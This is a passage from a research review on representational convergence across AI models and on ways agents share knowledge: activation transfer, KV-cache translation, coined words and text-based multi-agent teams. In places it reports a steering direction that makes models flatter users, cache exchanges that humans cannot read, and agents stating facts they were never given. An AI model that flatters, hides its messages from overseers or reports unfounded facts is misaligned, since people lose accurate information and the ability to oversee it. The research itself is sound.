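Later work has mostly supported a weaker form of convergence than Huh and colleagues proposed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. With thousands of activations per item and only a thousand items, CKA is well above zero even for random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

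To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured the best score that arose by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original comparison, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

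*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted how many links two models had in common. On the same 204 pairs, this agreement also remained after the correction and generally rose with model size. Agreement about distances was weak. When a 10% mismatch in length reduced a link's credit by about 60%, the models' score fell to 35% of its original value.

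Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They point out that 1,024 pictures are too few to test fine distinctions. If the collection contains only one other car, both models will pick it as the closest match to a car. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. As they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of language models or pairs of vision models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

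When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of all items, the overlap between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the difference. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with greater similarity to vision models.

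Some of the same results are encouraging for sharing between language models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models from different families arranged descriptions of pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog. For any two models, the distances between descriptions had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98. Gröger and You found that distances differed between vision and language models, but this doesn't show that they would differ in the same way between two language models.

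A more recent paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), suggests that even vision and language models may be easier to connect than these scores imply. It compares what activations do instead of how they are arranged. For each word, it finds the change in activations that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. These changes mostly matched across vision and language models after a single rotation. The researchers also took the change for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then named a different object in that region. But the second model had also learned from text, so this isn't a test of two models with nothing in common.

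### Features that recur and features that don't

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out whether one model has a particular concept that another lacks, which overall similarity scores don't show. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number" or "a nationality".

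*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for four language models together. The dictionary picks out the 32 most active features for any text, and two models processing the same text typically shared about 24 of them. A fifth model, OLMo, did just as well, although it was not used to train the dictionary. However, trained adapters had already converted every model's activations into a common format, so the result is better evidence of how well the models can be aligned than of how similar they were to begin with.

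Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences as well. They built a shared dictionary of features for two models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, and reserved some for each model alone. Qwen's reserved features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature pushed the model's answers in that direction. Comparing two other models, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

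They also used a linear converter to carry features from one model to the other. Many of the reserved features had a different effect in the second model. But a direction in Llama's activations that caused it to flatter the user had much the same effect in Qwen after they translated it through the shared features.

In these examples, the features found in only one model reflect attitudes and policies, which depend on what developers chose to train. They are poor evidence that the models have different concepts, since Llama can presumably represent the Communist Party without being inclined to agree with it. We also can't conclude much from the number of these features, because the researchers reserved 5% of the dictionary for them in advance.

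Counting features is an unreliable way to compare models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work which found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. So when a feature seems to be missing from one model, the autoencoder may just have failed to find it.

### How much people's concepts differ

People share a great deal of knowledge without having identical concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician twice, so the researchers could separate real differences from carelessness. They then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern.

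Even common nouns have an estimated ten to thirty variants of meaning, at least, in the population. The chance that two random people had the same variant ranged from 14 to 70% depending on the animal, and from 13 to 33% depending on the politician. A second experiment, in which 1,000 other people judged whether words like "smart" applied to each animal or politician, gave similar numbers of variants. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful.

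People were mostly unaware of these differences. They tended to expect about two-thirds of others to share their answer, even when almost nobody did.

On this evidence, separate learners could have measurably different concepts and still talk quickly and successfully about most things. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts, and notes that experts and laypeople know different amounts about the same words. But misunderstandings may go unnoticed. If the hospital and warehouse instances had slightly different concepts of a late delivery, most of their messages would still be understood correctly, and the misunderstood ones might look no different.

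These percentages aren't comparable with CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, because they depend on how finely the method divides people into groups. But researchers could ask several AI models the same questions about finches and whales and apply the same method to the answers. That would show whether models differ from one another more or less than people do.

### The world, the data or the design

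Independently trained models might be alike because they have all found categories that exist in the world. Huh and colleagues argue for this in an idealised case where pictures and sentences each record every event without losing anything. Events that often happen together then often appear together in both records. Some training methods make the similarity of two events reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. With these methods, a model trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would learn the same similarities.

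"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that different models converge on similar representations of the world, and it reports a test of this idea with colours. The test used two arrangements of colours, one derived from which colours appear near each other in photographs and the other from how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

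Real pictures and sentences lose different information. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about, and much of both ends up on the same websites. Koepke and colleagues therefore consider broad agreement between vision and language models unsurprising. The agreement would be better evidence about the world if the pictures came from cameras that nobody had aimed.

Language models probably resemble one another so closely in detail mainly because they learn from much the same text. They resemble one another far more than they resemble models that learn from images. Kornblith and colleagues found that later layers differ when the training images differ, which also suggests that data matters a lot.

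A network's design also has some effect. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) trained many small networks on three simple tasks and found that their representations grouped by design. Most large models now share the transformer design, which may make them more alike. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for human-like reasoning and might overlook other kinds of intelligence that would represent the world differently.

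Some philosophers doubt that similarity scores could ever show that models have found the true categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about, which is close to Quine's problem of telling whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because the underlying pattern of events in the world isn't a representation that models could converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus about what models are converging to. This dispute has little practical importance for sharing knowledge while the models are alike, since a converter works equally well whatever made them alike. It matters for predicting what happens when they stop learning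 from the same human sources.

### Learning that no human text contains

If language models are alike because they train on shared text, they could grow apart as they learn more from their own experience, but if the similarity comes from learning about the same world, it should last wherever they study the same things.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect large models to develop similar representations. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. Larger models are more likely to find the best one. Training also favours simple solutions, so large models shouldn't develop complicated ones just because they have the capacity. All three reasons would apply to superintelligent systems at least as strongly as to today's models. Two such systems that each ran thousands of physics experiments would have to predict the same results, and there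 may be few simple ways to do that.

But Huh and colleagues also say that models with access to different information can't converge fully. At best, they expect the models to become as similar as their shared information allows. They add that systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or keeping a car in its lane, might have little in common, because each can use shortcuts that would be useless for anything else. The hospital and warehouse instances are somewhere in between. They would probably keep the broad understanding of the world they started with, while the weights they adapted to billing or deliveries became more specialised.

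Koepke and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of data agreed on broad categories but disagreed on fine distinctions, which make up much of what an expert has to teach. If one superintelligent system had studied materials through an electron microscope and another through chemical reactions, they might easily agree on what a metal is but still need a long time to explain to each other why one alloy fails.

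None of these experiments tests that situation, since the models all learned from text people wrote or images people collected. A fairer test would train several models from different random starts on measurements nobody had described in words, with some models using data from the same instruments and others using data from different ones. If the models with different instruments still made the same fine distinctions, that would be much stronger evidence that the world itself makes independently trained models alike.

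## Experiments in which models exchange internal states instead of words

Language models represent text in similar ways, so one model might be able to use another's internal data with little conversion. Researchers have built several systems that try this. Ben Goertzel and Eric Drexler had each designed a language for machines before any of these systems existed, and their reasons help show what raw data might fail to convey.

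### Two proposals for a machine language

*Mindplexes* (Goertzel, 2003) described an AI system called Novamente that stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Two Novamentes could send each other pieces of their networks. But a node's meaning comes largely from its links to other nodes, which have links of their own, so a Novamente would have to send a copy of its entire mind to transmit one thought accurately.

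Goertzel's solution was Psynese, a shared vocabulary of standard nodes that approximate the most important ideas in a community of Novamentes. To tell the hospital instance that a supplier is unreliable, the warehouse instance could link the supplier to the standard node for "unreliable". If the standard meaning isn't close enough, it could choose a different vocabulary, or send its own node with links that define it, such as "often late" and "short of cash". It might have to define those terms too, but eventually it treats the standard meanings as close enough.

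Psynese would therefore still be approximate, but Goertzel expected it to be much less ambiguous than human language, because a Novamente could point directly to a node instead of using words like "it" and "this". In *Communication Between Artificial Minds* (2014), Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller give the example of "the accountant cooked the books", where adding a link to "accounting" would lead the receiver to the right meanings of "cooked" and "books".

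Goertzel also thought that Novamentes would come to think in Psynese, much as people think in language. The server that held the vocabulary would then influence all of them, and he proposed giving it a mind and goals of its own. Its contents would be roughly an average of the community's thoughts. He called the result a mindplex, a group of minds that each have their own conscious focus and also share a collective one. Neither the individuals nor the whole would dominate a mindplex, whereas individuals dominate a human group and the whole dominates a healthy brain. The members would keep their independence, but the server would continually nudge what they thought and said.

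For neural networks, Goertzel's problem is most serious between independently trained models, because copies of the same model already share most or all of the weights that give the data their meaning.

*Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, which replace words with embeddings and grammar with networks of links. An embedding can represent any word, as well as things that no word describes. Drexler's *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* gives the example of faces, whose small differences are hard to put into words but easy to record in a list of about a hundred numbers.

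*QNRs*, Drexler's full report, lists communication between agents as one use, but his main interest is a large store of knowledge that many systems could read and add to. He doubts that weights are a good place to keep detailed facts. For instance, he finds it implausible that training a huge network is the best way to store the first 824 digits of pi, which language models had memorised. Knowledge in weights is also prone to error and hard to correct, so a system that copied another's weights would copy its mistakes. In a shared store, each claim would be a separate object that someone could label with its source, correct or delete.

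A store of ordinary text has the same advantages, but Drexler argues in a later essay, *Large Knowledge Models*, that combining knowledge and rewriting it as text degrades its meaning, and that embeddings could preserve more of the meaning.

One reader of *QNR prospects* objected that a learning system would put its most useful knowledge into whatever part its designers had left unconstrained. Drexler replied that networks would keep their skills and that the store would complement them. Under that division, the insurer's rule about dates would go into the store, but the warehouse instance's skill at recognizing failing suppliers would probably stay in its weights. QNRs would also need something like Goertzel's shared vocabulary, since even a very expressive language is useless to a reader who has learned different meanings for its symbols.

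### Sending averages of words

The first experiments stayed close to ordinary language. When a language model writes, anyone who reads the text sees only the tokens it chose, and not the probabilities it gave to the others. In CIPHER, a method from Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, the model sends an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

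vector sent = p₁·e₁ + p₂·e₂ + … + p_V·e_V

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a model working on a sum gives the next digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 6. In text it would probably write "9". In CIPHER it sends 0.6 times the embedding for "9" plus 0.4 times the embedding for "6", so the receiver also gets the information that 6 was a serious possibility.

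CIPHER needs no training. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, but their embeddings can differ. When LLaMA-65B sends a message to LLaMA2-70B, it averages LLaMA2-70B's embeddings, weighted by its own token probabilities.

Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER in debates, where two models answer a question and then revise their answers after seeing each other's. With two copies of LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER beat text debate on all five tests, by between 0.8 percentage points on psychology questions and 3.9 on arithmetic. Across all the models they tried, the gain was between 0.5 and 5.0 points. Some of these gains are too small to be strong evidence that CIPHER is better. On school mathematics problems, the score rose from 64.8% to 66.0%, which is two or three questions out of 200, while the score for text debate varied by about 2.4 points.

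Another experiment gives better evidence that the extra information matters. The models did about as well as with full CIPHER when they sent averages only where they were uncertain and ordinary tokens elsewhere. Accuracy fell sharply when they instead sent averages only where they were confident. The benefit seems to come from passing on uncertainty that text leaves out. CIPHER doesn't save time, though, because the sender must produce one vector for every token it would have written.

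### Inserting one model's activations into another

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) pass an activation from one model to another instead of text. They run the receiver up to its 26th layer, replace its activation for the last token with the sender's activation from the same layer, and let the receiver finish. For a model with 3 billion weights, the message is a single list of 3,072 numbers. They take it before the final layers because a model's activations seem to hold the most information about the things mentioned in a text around the middle of the computation, and later to lose whatever doesn't help predict the next word.

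Their clearest test used two identical copies of a model, a sender and a receiver, and only the sender had the necessary facts. In one game, the sender was told that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver had to say which country she was in. In another, the sender had news about three companies, and the receiver had to choose an investment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

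| What the receiver had | Countries, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Investments, 3B model | Investments, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0 | 2 | 39 | 54 |
| A message the sender wrote | 69 | 77 | 74 | 86 |
| The sender's activation | 78 | 83 | 90 | 96 |
| The sender's original text | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

Activations outperformed written messages in every column, with less than a quarter of the computation. But the last row is also text, and it shows that the receiver would have done better with the sender's sentence about Alice, forwarded word for word, than it did with the activation. The activation therefore outperformed only the poor messages that small models wrote, so the test is weak evidence about the limits of language. Ramesh and Li also chose the 26th layer partly because it worked well in these games, which slightly favours activations.

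In a second set of tests, two different models both saw the question, so the sender could add only its own understanding. A Llama model with 3 billion weights sent an activation to one with 8 billion. Compared with debate in text, this raised scores on five of seven tests, made no difference on one, and lowered the score on school mathematics from 75% to 64%. The paper's largest reported improvement, 27%, is a relative increase, from 37% to 47% on logic questions.

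Part of the improvement may have little to do with communication. The law questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%, but on their own, the small model scored 0% and the larger one 20%. Presumably the models often failed to answer in the required form, and an inserted activation might fix that without conveying any legal knowledge.

The method also worked without a converter between some models from different families. Ramesh and Li suggest this is because they replace only one token's activation, or because the two models represent things in similar ways. Training a converter on 3,072 ordinary sentences raised the law score from 30% to 45% but lowered the psychology score from 85% to 70%.

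Knowledge sharing doesn't easily explain some of the results. Two small Qwen models solved 20% and 35% of the mathematics problems alone, and 70% when the weaker one sent the stronger one a single activation. A useful test would be to give the receiver an activation from an unrelated question. If its score rose about as much, the activation must be changing how the receiver answers rather than giving it information about the problem.

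### Translating stored attention states

A model's KV cache, the keys and values it computes for every token, is a much larger message than the tokens themselves. In Qwen3-8B, each token adds 73,728 numbers to the cache (8 heads × 128 numbers × 36 layers, for both keys and values). At 16 bits per number, that is 1.2 million bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits.

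The receiver could have computed most of those bits itself. The text and the sender's weights completely determine the cache, so an identical copy that reads the same text produces the same cache. A sender can add something new only if it has read different text or has different weights.

In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a model's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.4% when it read some worked examples before a question. When the researchers deleted the cache for the examples after the model had read the question but before it answered, it still scored 62.3%, so most of the benefit had passed into the cache for the question. An identical copy could use that cache without seeing the examples.

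For different models, Fu and colleagues train a converter. Both models read the question, and the converter uses both caches to work out a correction, which it adds to the receiver's own:

new cache = receiver's cache + correction(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The converter also learns which of the receiver's layers to leave alone. Neither model's weights change. Before training, the researchers have to match the two models' tokens, because the models may split the same words differently. They also have to match the models' layers, pairing them from the last one backwards. They trained each converter on 500,000 examples. One converter had 478 million weights, nearly as many as the 596 million they trained when they fine-tuned the receiver itself.

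With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different senders, Cache-to-Cache was on average 3.1 to 5.4 points more accurate than having the sender write an analysis of the question. On a typical question from one test, Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to convert the cache. Text took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write 80 tokens. Overall, Cache-to-Cache was 3.5 times as fast as text with one sender and 1.5 times as fast with another. It was 14 times as fast with the third, which often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much.

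Fu and colleagues also used the same model as both sender and receiver, and the results show that little of the gain came from having a second model.

| Setup | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver fine-tuned, with no sender | 41.5% |
| A text message from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Converter, with the receiver as its own sender | 46.4% |
| Converter, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender | 48.0% |

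The converter added 11 points, but 9.5 of them appeared even when no second model was involved, so only about 1.5 came from using a different sender. A converter paired with the receiver itself also beat the text message, so the comparison with text partly measures the benefit of training on 500,000 examples, which the models that communicated in text did not get.

Instead of adding a correction to the receiver's cache, the researchers also tried replacing it with the converted cache. Average accuracy fell to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing. With this method, the receiver can use information from the sender's cache only if it has already processed the question itself.

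### Later work on sharing caches

Training a converter for every pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Ten models that each send to all the others need 90 converters. If each model instead had one converter into a common format and one out of it, as in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, ten models would need only 20. The common format would serve much the same purpose as the vocabulary in Psynese.

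*Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) reviews several ways to make cache sharing more efficient. Latent Cache Flow uses smaller converters. Other methods move caches between identical copies of a model. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so if the same paragraph follows different instructions in the two copies, the receiver has to adjust the cache or recompute parts of it.

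Khare's own method, CacheFuse, needs no training. It requires two models whose caches have the same shape, and takes a weighted average of them:

new cache = θ · (sender's cache) + (1 − θ) · (receiver's cache)

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a test of basic science rose from 78.0% to 86.6% when Qwen3-8B sent it internal states. With a one-sentence text hint instead, it scored 83.8%, and Qwen3-8B scored 85.0% alone. The combination beat either model alone, but anyone who has already loaded the larger one could get most of the benefit by asking it directly.

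When the smaller model sent to the larger one, text worked better on all four tests. Replacing the receiver's cache entirely worked fairly well from the 8-billion-weight model to the 4-billion-weight one, scoring 83.5% on a harder science test. The score fell to 39.2% in the opposite direction, and to the level of guessing for two smaller Qwen models. It would be surprising if the two larger models could use each other's caches this well with entirely separate origins, so it would be worth knowing what they have in common.

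### More information or less writing

The table compares each method with communication in text. A positive number means that the method was more accurate.

| Method | What the sender transmits | Training needed | Between different models | Accuracy compared with text | Time compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER (Pham and colleagues) | One averaged embedding per token | None | Only with the same tokens | +0.5 to +5.0 points | No fewer steps |
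| Inserted activation (Ramesh and Li) | One activation | None, or a simple converter | Yes, with uneven results | −11 to +11 points on seven tests | Less than a quarter of the computation |
| Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues) | The whole cache for the question | A converter for each pair | Yes | +3.1 to +5.4 points on average | 1.5 to 14 times as fast |
| CacheFuse (Khare) | The whole cache for the question | None | Only with caches of the same shape | −2.1 to +5.3 points | First word up to 12 times sooner; whole answer 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast |

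Exchanging internal states saves time because models write one token at a time but can read a long text or convert a cache all at once. Any method in which the sender doesn't have to write out its message will therefore be faster, and the saving grows with the length of the message. The overall speedup is smaller if the receiver has to write a long answer of its own, which is why CacheFuse produced the first word 12 times sooner but finished the whole answer only 1.5 times as fast.

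The evidence that internal states convey extra information is weaker. CIPHER conveys a model's uncertainty, and a cache can carry the effect of examples that the receiver was not given. But in the test with Alice, the original sentence worked better than the activation, and most of the gain from Cache-to-Cache did not require a second model. For one pair of models, CacheFuse beat text mostly because the text hints were bad. A hint from Qwen3-0.6B lowered the larger Qwen3-1.7B's score on the harder science test from 73.9% to 70.3%. Khare reports the value of θ that worked best, so CacheFuse could avoid this harm by giving the sender little weight. Even then, it scored at most about one point higher than the receiver alone.

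Writing can itself be useful, because a model that writes out an analysis does more thinking about the problem than one that only reads it. This may be why text did so much better than activations on mathematics in Ramesh and Li's main experiment. A fairer comparison would let the sender reason without a length limit and then transmit either its text or the cache of its reasoning.

Sending a cache between machines would also reduce the saving. Fu and Khare each measured speed on a single processor, where moving a cache takes almost no time. In Qwen3-8B, the cache for the 100,000-word handbook from the earlier example would take up about 20 gigabytes, while the text itself is less than a megabyte. A link of 400 gigabits a second could send the cache in 0.4 seconds, but an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second would take 26 minutes, slightly longer than a model would take to write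 the handbook.

None of these methods changes the receiver's weights, so they can share a judgement without the skill behind it. If the warehouse instance read a supplier's records and sent its cache, the hospital instance might learn that this supplier was about to fail, but it would have to query the warehouse instance again about the next supplier.

People cannot read activations or caches directly, although they can match CIPHER's vectors to the nearest words.

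### Coining words for machine concepts

Models could also keep using language and add new words to it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes this for communication between people and machines, and tests a simple version. The researchers added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using examples of better and worse responses. They made one word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. A third stands for what the model rates as a good response, and using it in a prompt helps people see what such responses are like.

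The paper accepts that a long enough description might work as well as a new word, but a single word can combine with others, as "house" does in "courthouse". A new word also makes readers less likely to assume a familiar meaning. The researchers suggest writing sentiment_M for a model's own concept of sentiment, because it probably differs from ours. The warehouse instance could likewise use late_W for a delivery that breaks a supplier's usual pattern, which would show the hospital instance that the concept differs from its own idea of lateness.

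Some machine concepts can be taught to people. The paper describes earlier work in which researchers found new strategies in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Two AI systems could coin words in the same way. The sender would supply examples, and the receiver would train its own embedding for the word. This would work even between models whose internal codes had nothing in common, since each would learn the word in its own way. However, a new embedding changes only the network's input. It can give the hospital instance a name for a distinction its weights already let it make, but the instance would need more training to use a word for a distinction it can't yet make.

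## How teams of AI agents share knowledge in practice

Teams of AI agents today normally share what they learn as text. One agent sends another a message, or writes to a file or memory store that both can read. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts teams by who can write to whom. In a centralised team, one agent hands out tasks and collects the results. In a decentralised team, every agent can write to every other, and hybrid teams combine the two. The members of an independent team work alone, and a final step joins their answers. Teams lose information because they have to compress what each member knows into messages, whereas a single agent has its whole history in one context.

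### Shared memory and the next training run

A shared memory store lets developers start new agents with the same long-term memory, as *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out, much as Bostrom imagined copies with synchronised databases. Human organisations can't do this. If the hospital instance saved the insurer's rule about misordered dates to the store, every billing instance the company started afterwards could use it in its first minute. Each would still have to look up the rule at the right moment, because the store doesn't change the instances' weights.

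A developer can add what instances learn to a later model's weights by training that model on records of their work. This possibility led to a dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using OpenAI's products to work on closely related problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI (2026) denied that its researchers or agents had seen the mathematicians' work before its release. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

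Willison (2026), a software developer, asked in a blog post about the announcement what companies mean when they say they use customers' data to improve their models. Willison also asked whether, if someone partly solved a great problem with ChatGPT, a later model could help a rival finish it first. An OpenAI employee once told Willison that the company works hard to stop its models from repeating customers' secret access keys, but would not describe how. Training on customers' data could pass one instance's work to every later instance without anyone outside the company knowing what was passed on.

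OpenAI's account shows that a team's weights can change quickly. Its agents worked on the problem for less than four days, and in that time the company moved them to a further trained version of their model. But OpenAI doesn't say that this version learned anything from the agents' own work, and it gives no timetable for training on what its instances learn in use. Frequently moving agents to new versions is different from having copies pool their experience by periodically averaging their weights.

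### Facts that stay with one agent

Sharing through text works only if agents write down the right things. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with hidden-profile tasks, which social psychologists designed for groups of people. In these tasks, everyone knows a set of facts that points to a wrong answer. Members also have private facts, which point to the right answer when combined. The researchers don't tell anyone that the others know different things.

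In one task, four agents choose one of three places to take refuge. They all know that West City has hotels ready with supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. These facts together rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the answer is North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the blocked trails.

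Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks, and gave it to groups of agents that all ran the same model. They also gave three of the tasks to people.

| Group | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (three tasks) | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (three tasks) | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (65 tasks) | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
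| Average of 15 models (65 tasks) | 8.2–21.7% (range) | 30.1% | 80.7% |

People failed in much the same way as the models. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and got worse with 20. Groups of three agents were right 51% of the time and groups of seven 2%, although the larger groups had different tasks and the decline between those sizes was uneven.

Li and colleagues changed the discussion rules on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them.

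| Rules | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighs the evidence and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent posts all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but failed to mention them to each other. The improvements probably look larger here than they would on the whole benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% with ordinary discussion. Even so, the simple rule "share a fact and doubt the favourite" recovered most of the loss.

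Adding a dissenter helped some models and harmed others. When the researchers told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the rest, accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31% on these tasks.

HiddenBench is close to a worst case, because the facts that every agent knows always point to a wrong answer. But the facts are easy to share, because each agent has only a handful and can post them all in one message. An instance that has spent a month in a warehouse would have to choose what to pass on.

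### Same weights, different contexts

All the agents in a HiddenBench group run the same weights, so they start with the same concepts. They mislead one another because they have read different information and don't account for that difference. The argument that separate learners will develop different concepts implies that they will misunderstand each other, but these experiments show that copies with the same concepts can also misinform each other.

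Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found that this happens even when agents know from the start that their partner has other information. They divided 32 problems between two copies of a model, let the copies exchange messages, and compared their score with that of one copy that had the whole problem:

collaboration tax = (score of one copy with everything) − (score of two copies with half each)

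The single copy solved most of the problems easily, so the difference in scores mainly reflects the difficulty of working together. Of the 11 models tested, from seven companies, the weakest lost about half their score when they worked in pairs. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the strongest, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lower in pairs.

Every model lost most on spatial problems, where there are many ways to describe the same place. Suppose two copies each have half of a maze, and one numbers the rows from the top while the other numbers them from the bottom. Both copies understand both conventions, but "row 2" in a message means a different place to each. To an observer, this would look just like a difference in concepts. Either copy could clear up the confusion by asking which convention the other is using, but it may not think to ask.

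Teams of AI agents often fail to share what they know. In the conversations that failed, agents stated things that were in neither half of the problem, didn't ask for the information they lacked, and answered without first listing the combined facts. Their partners then accepted the answer without working it out again. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt for each of these habits, which closed a substantial part of the gap. This is good evidence that much of the loss came from how the agents conversed, since a few lines of instructions could not have made the models much better at reasoning.

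Agents can also lose information by sharing conclusions in place of evidence, even if every conclusion is correct. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can truthfully report only a 50% chance that they match, like Alice and Bob with their two coins. Chu and Shen measure the loss as

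information lost = H(Y | reports) − H(Y | all the evidence)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y. For the connectors, the reports leave one bit of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the reports lose everything that matters. In a harder version with several specifications to compare, three different models got 44 of 60 cases right when the system combined the agents' probabilities, and all 60 when it forwarded the specifications.

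Conclusions are enough in some situations. Suppose several agents each read a separate sensor on one machine, and the sensors err independently. If the machine was equally likely to be working or broken beforehand, anyone can combine the agents' probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on by multiplying the odds:

odds that it is broken = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] · [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] · …

Multiplying the odds from two reports of 70% gives 49 to 9, or about 84%, the same conclusion an agent that saw both readings would reach. Chu and Shen found that combining their Qwen models' reports this way gave the exact answer for every pattern of readings they tried.

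The other difficulty is knowing which evidence to send. For example, one agent might have a repair manual with 64 yes-or-no entries while another has the error code to look up. If the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, it has to send about 64 bits to be sure of including the right entry. If the other agent first sends the code, which takes 6 bits, the reply takes only one. With room for 64 tokens of messages, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions about manuals of 16 or 64 entries correctly when one asked the other first, but only 74 when the manual's owner sent whatever fit. Sending the whole manual in a compact encoding worked as well as asking.

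However, a receiver can get a complete message and still fail to use it. When Chu and Shen sent a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the receiver answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it answered all 25 only when given more room to reason. Another model, Gemma, often failed to send the error code. These were small models, but any sender that doesn't know the question must either send everything or wait for someone to ask. The warehouse instance faces this choice whenever it writes notes for the hospital.

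### When adding agents helps

In most working teams, developers divide up a job that one agent could attempt, hoping to do it better or faster, rather than starting with evidence already split among the agents. Kim and colleagues tested how well this works in 260 combinations of model, team design and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents comparable amounts of computing.

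| Task | One agent's score | Best team's score | Relative change, from worst team to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
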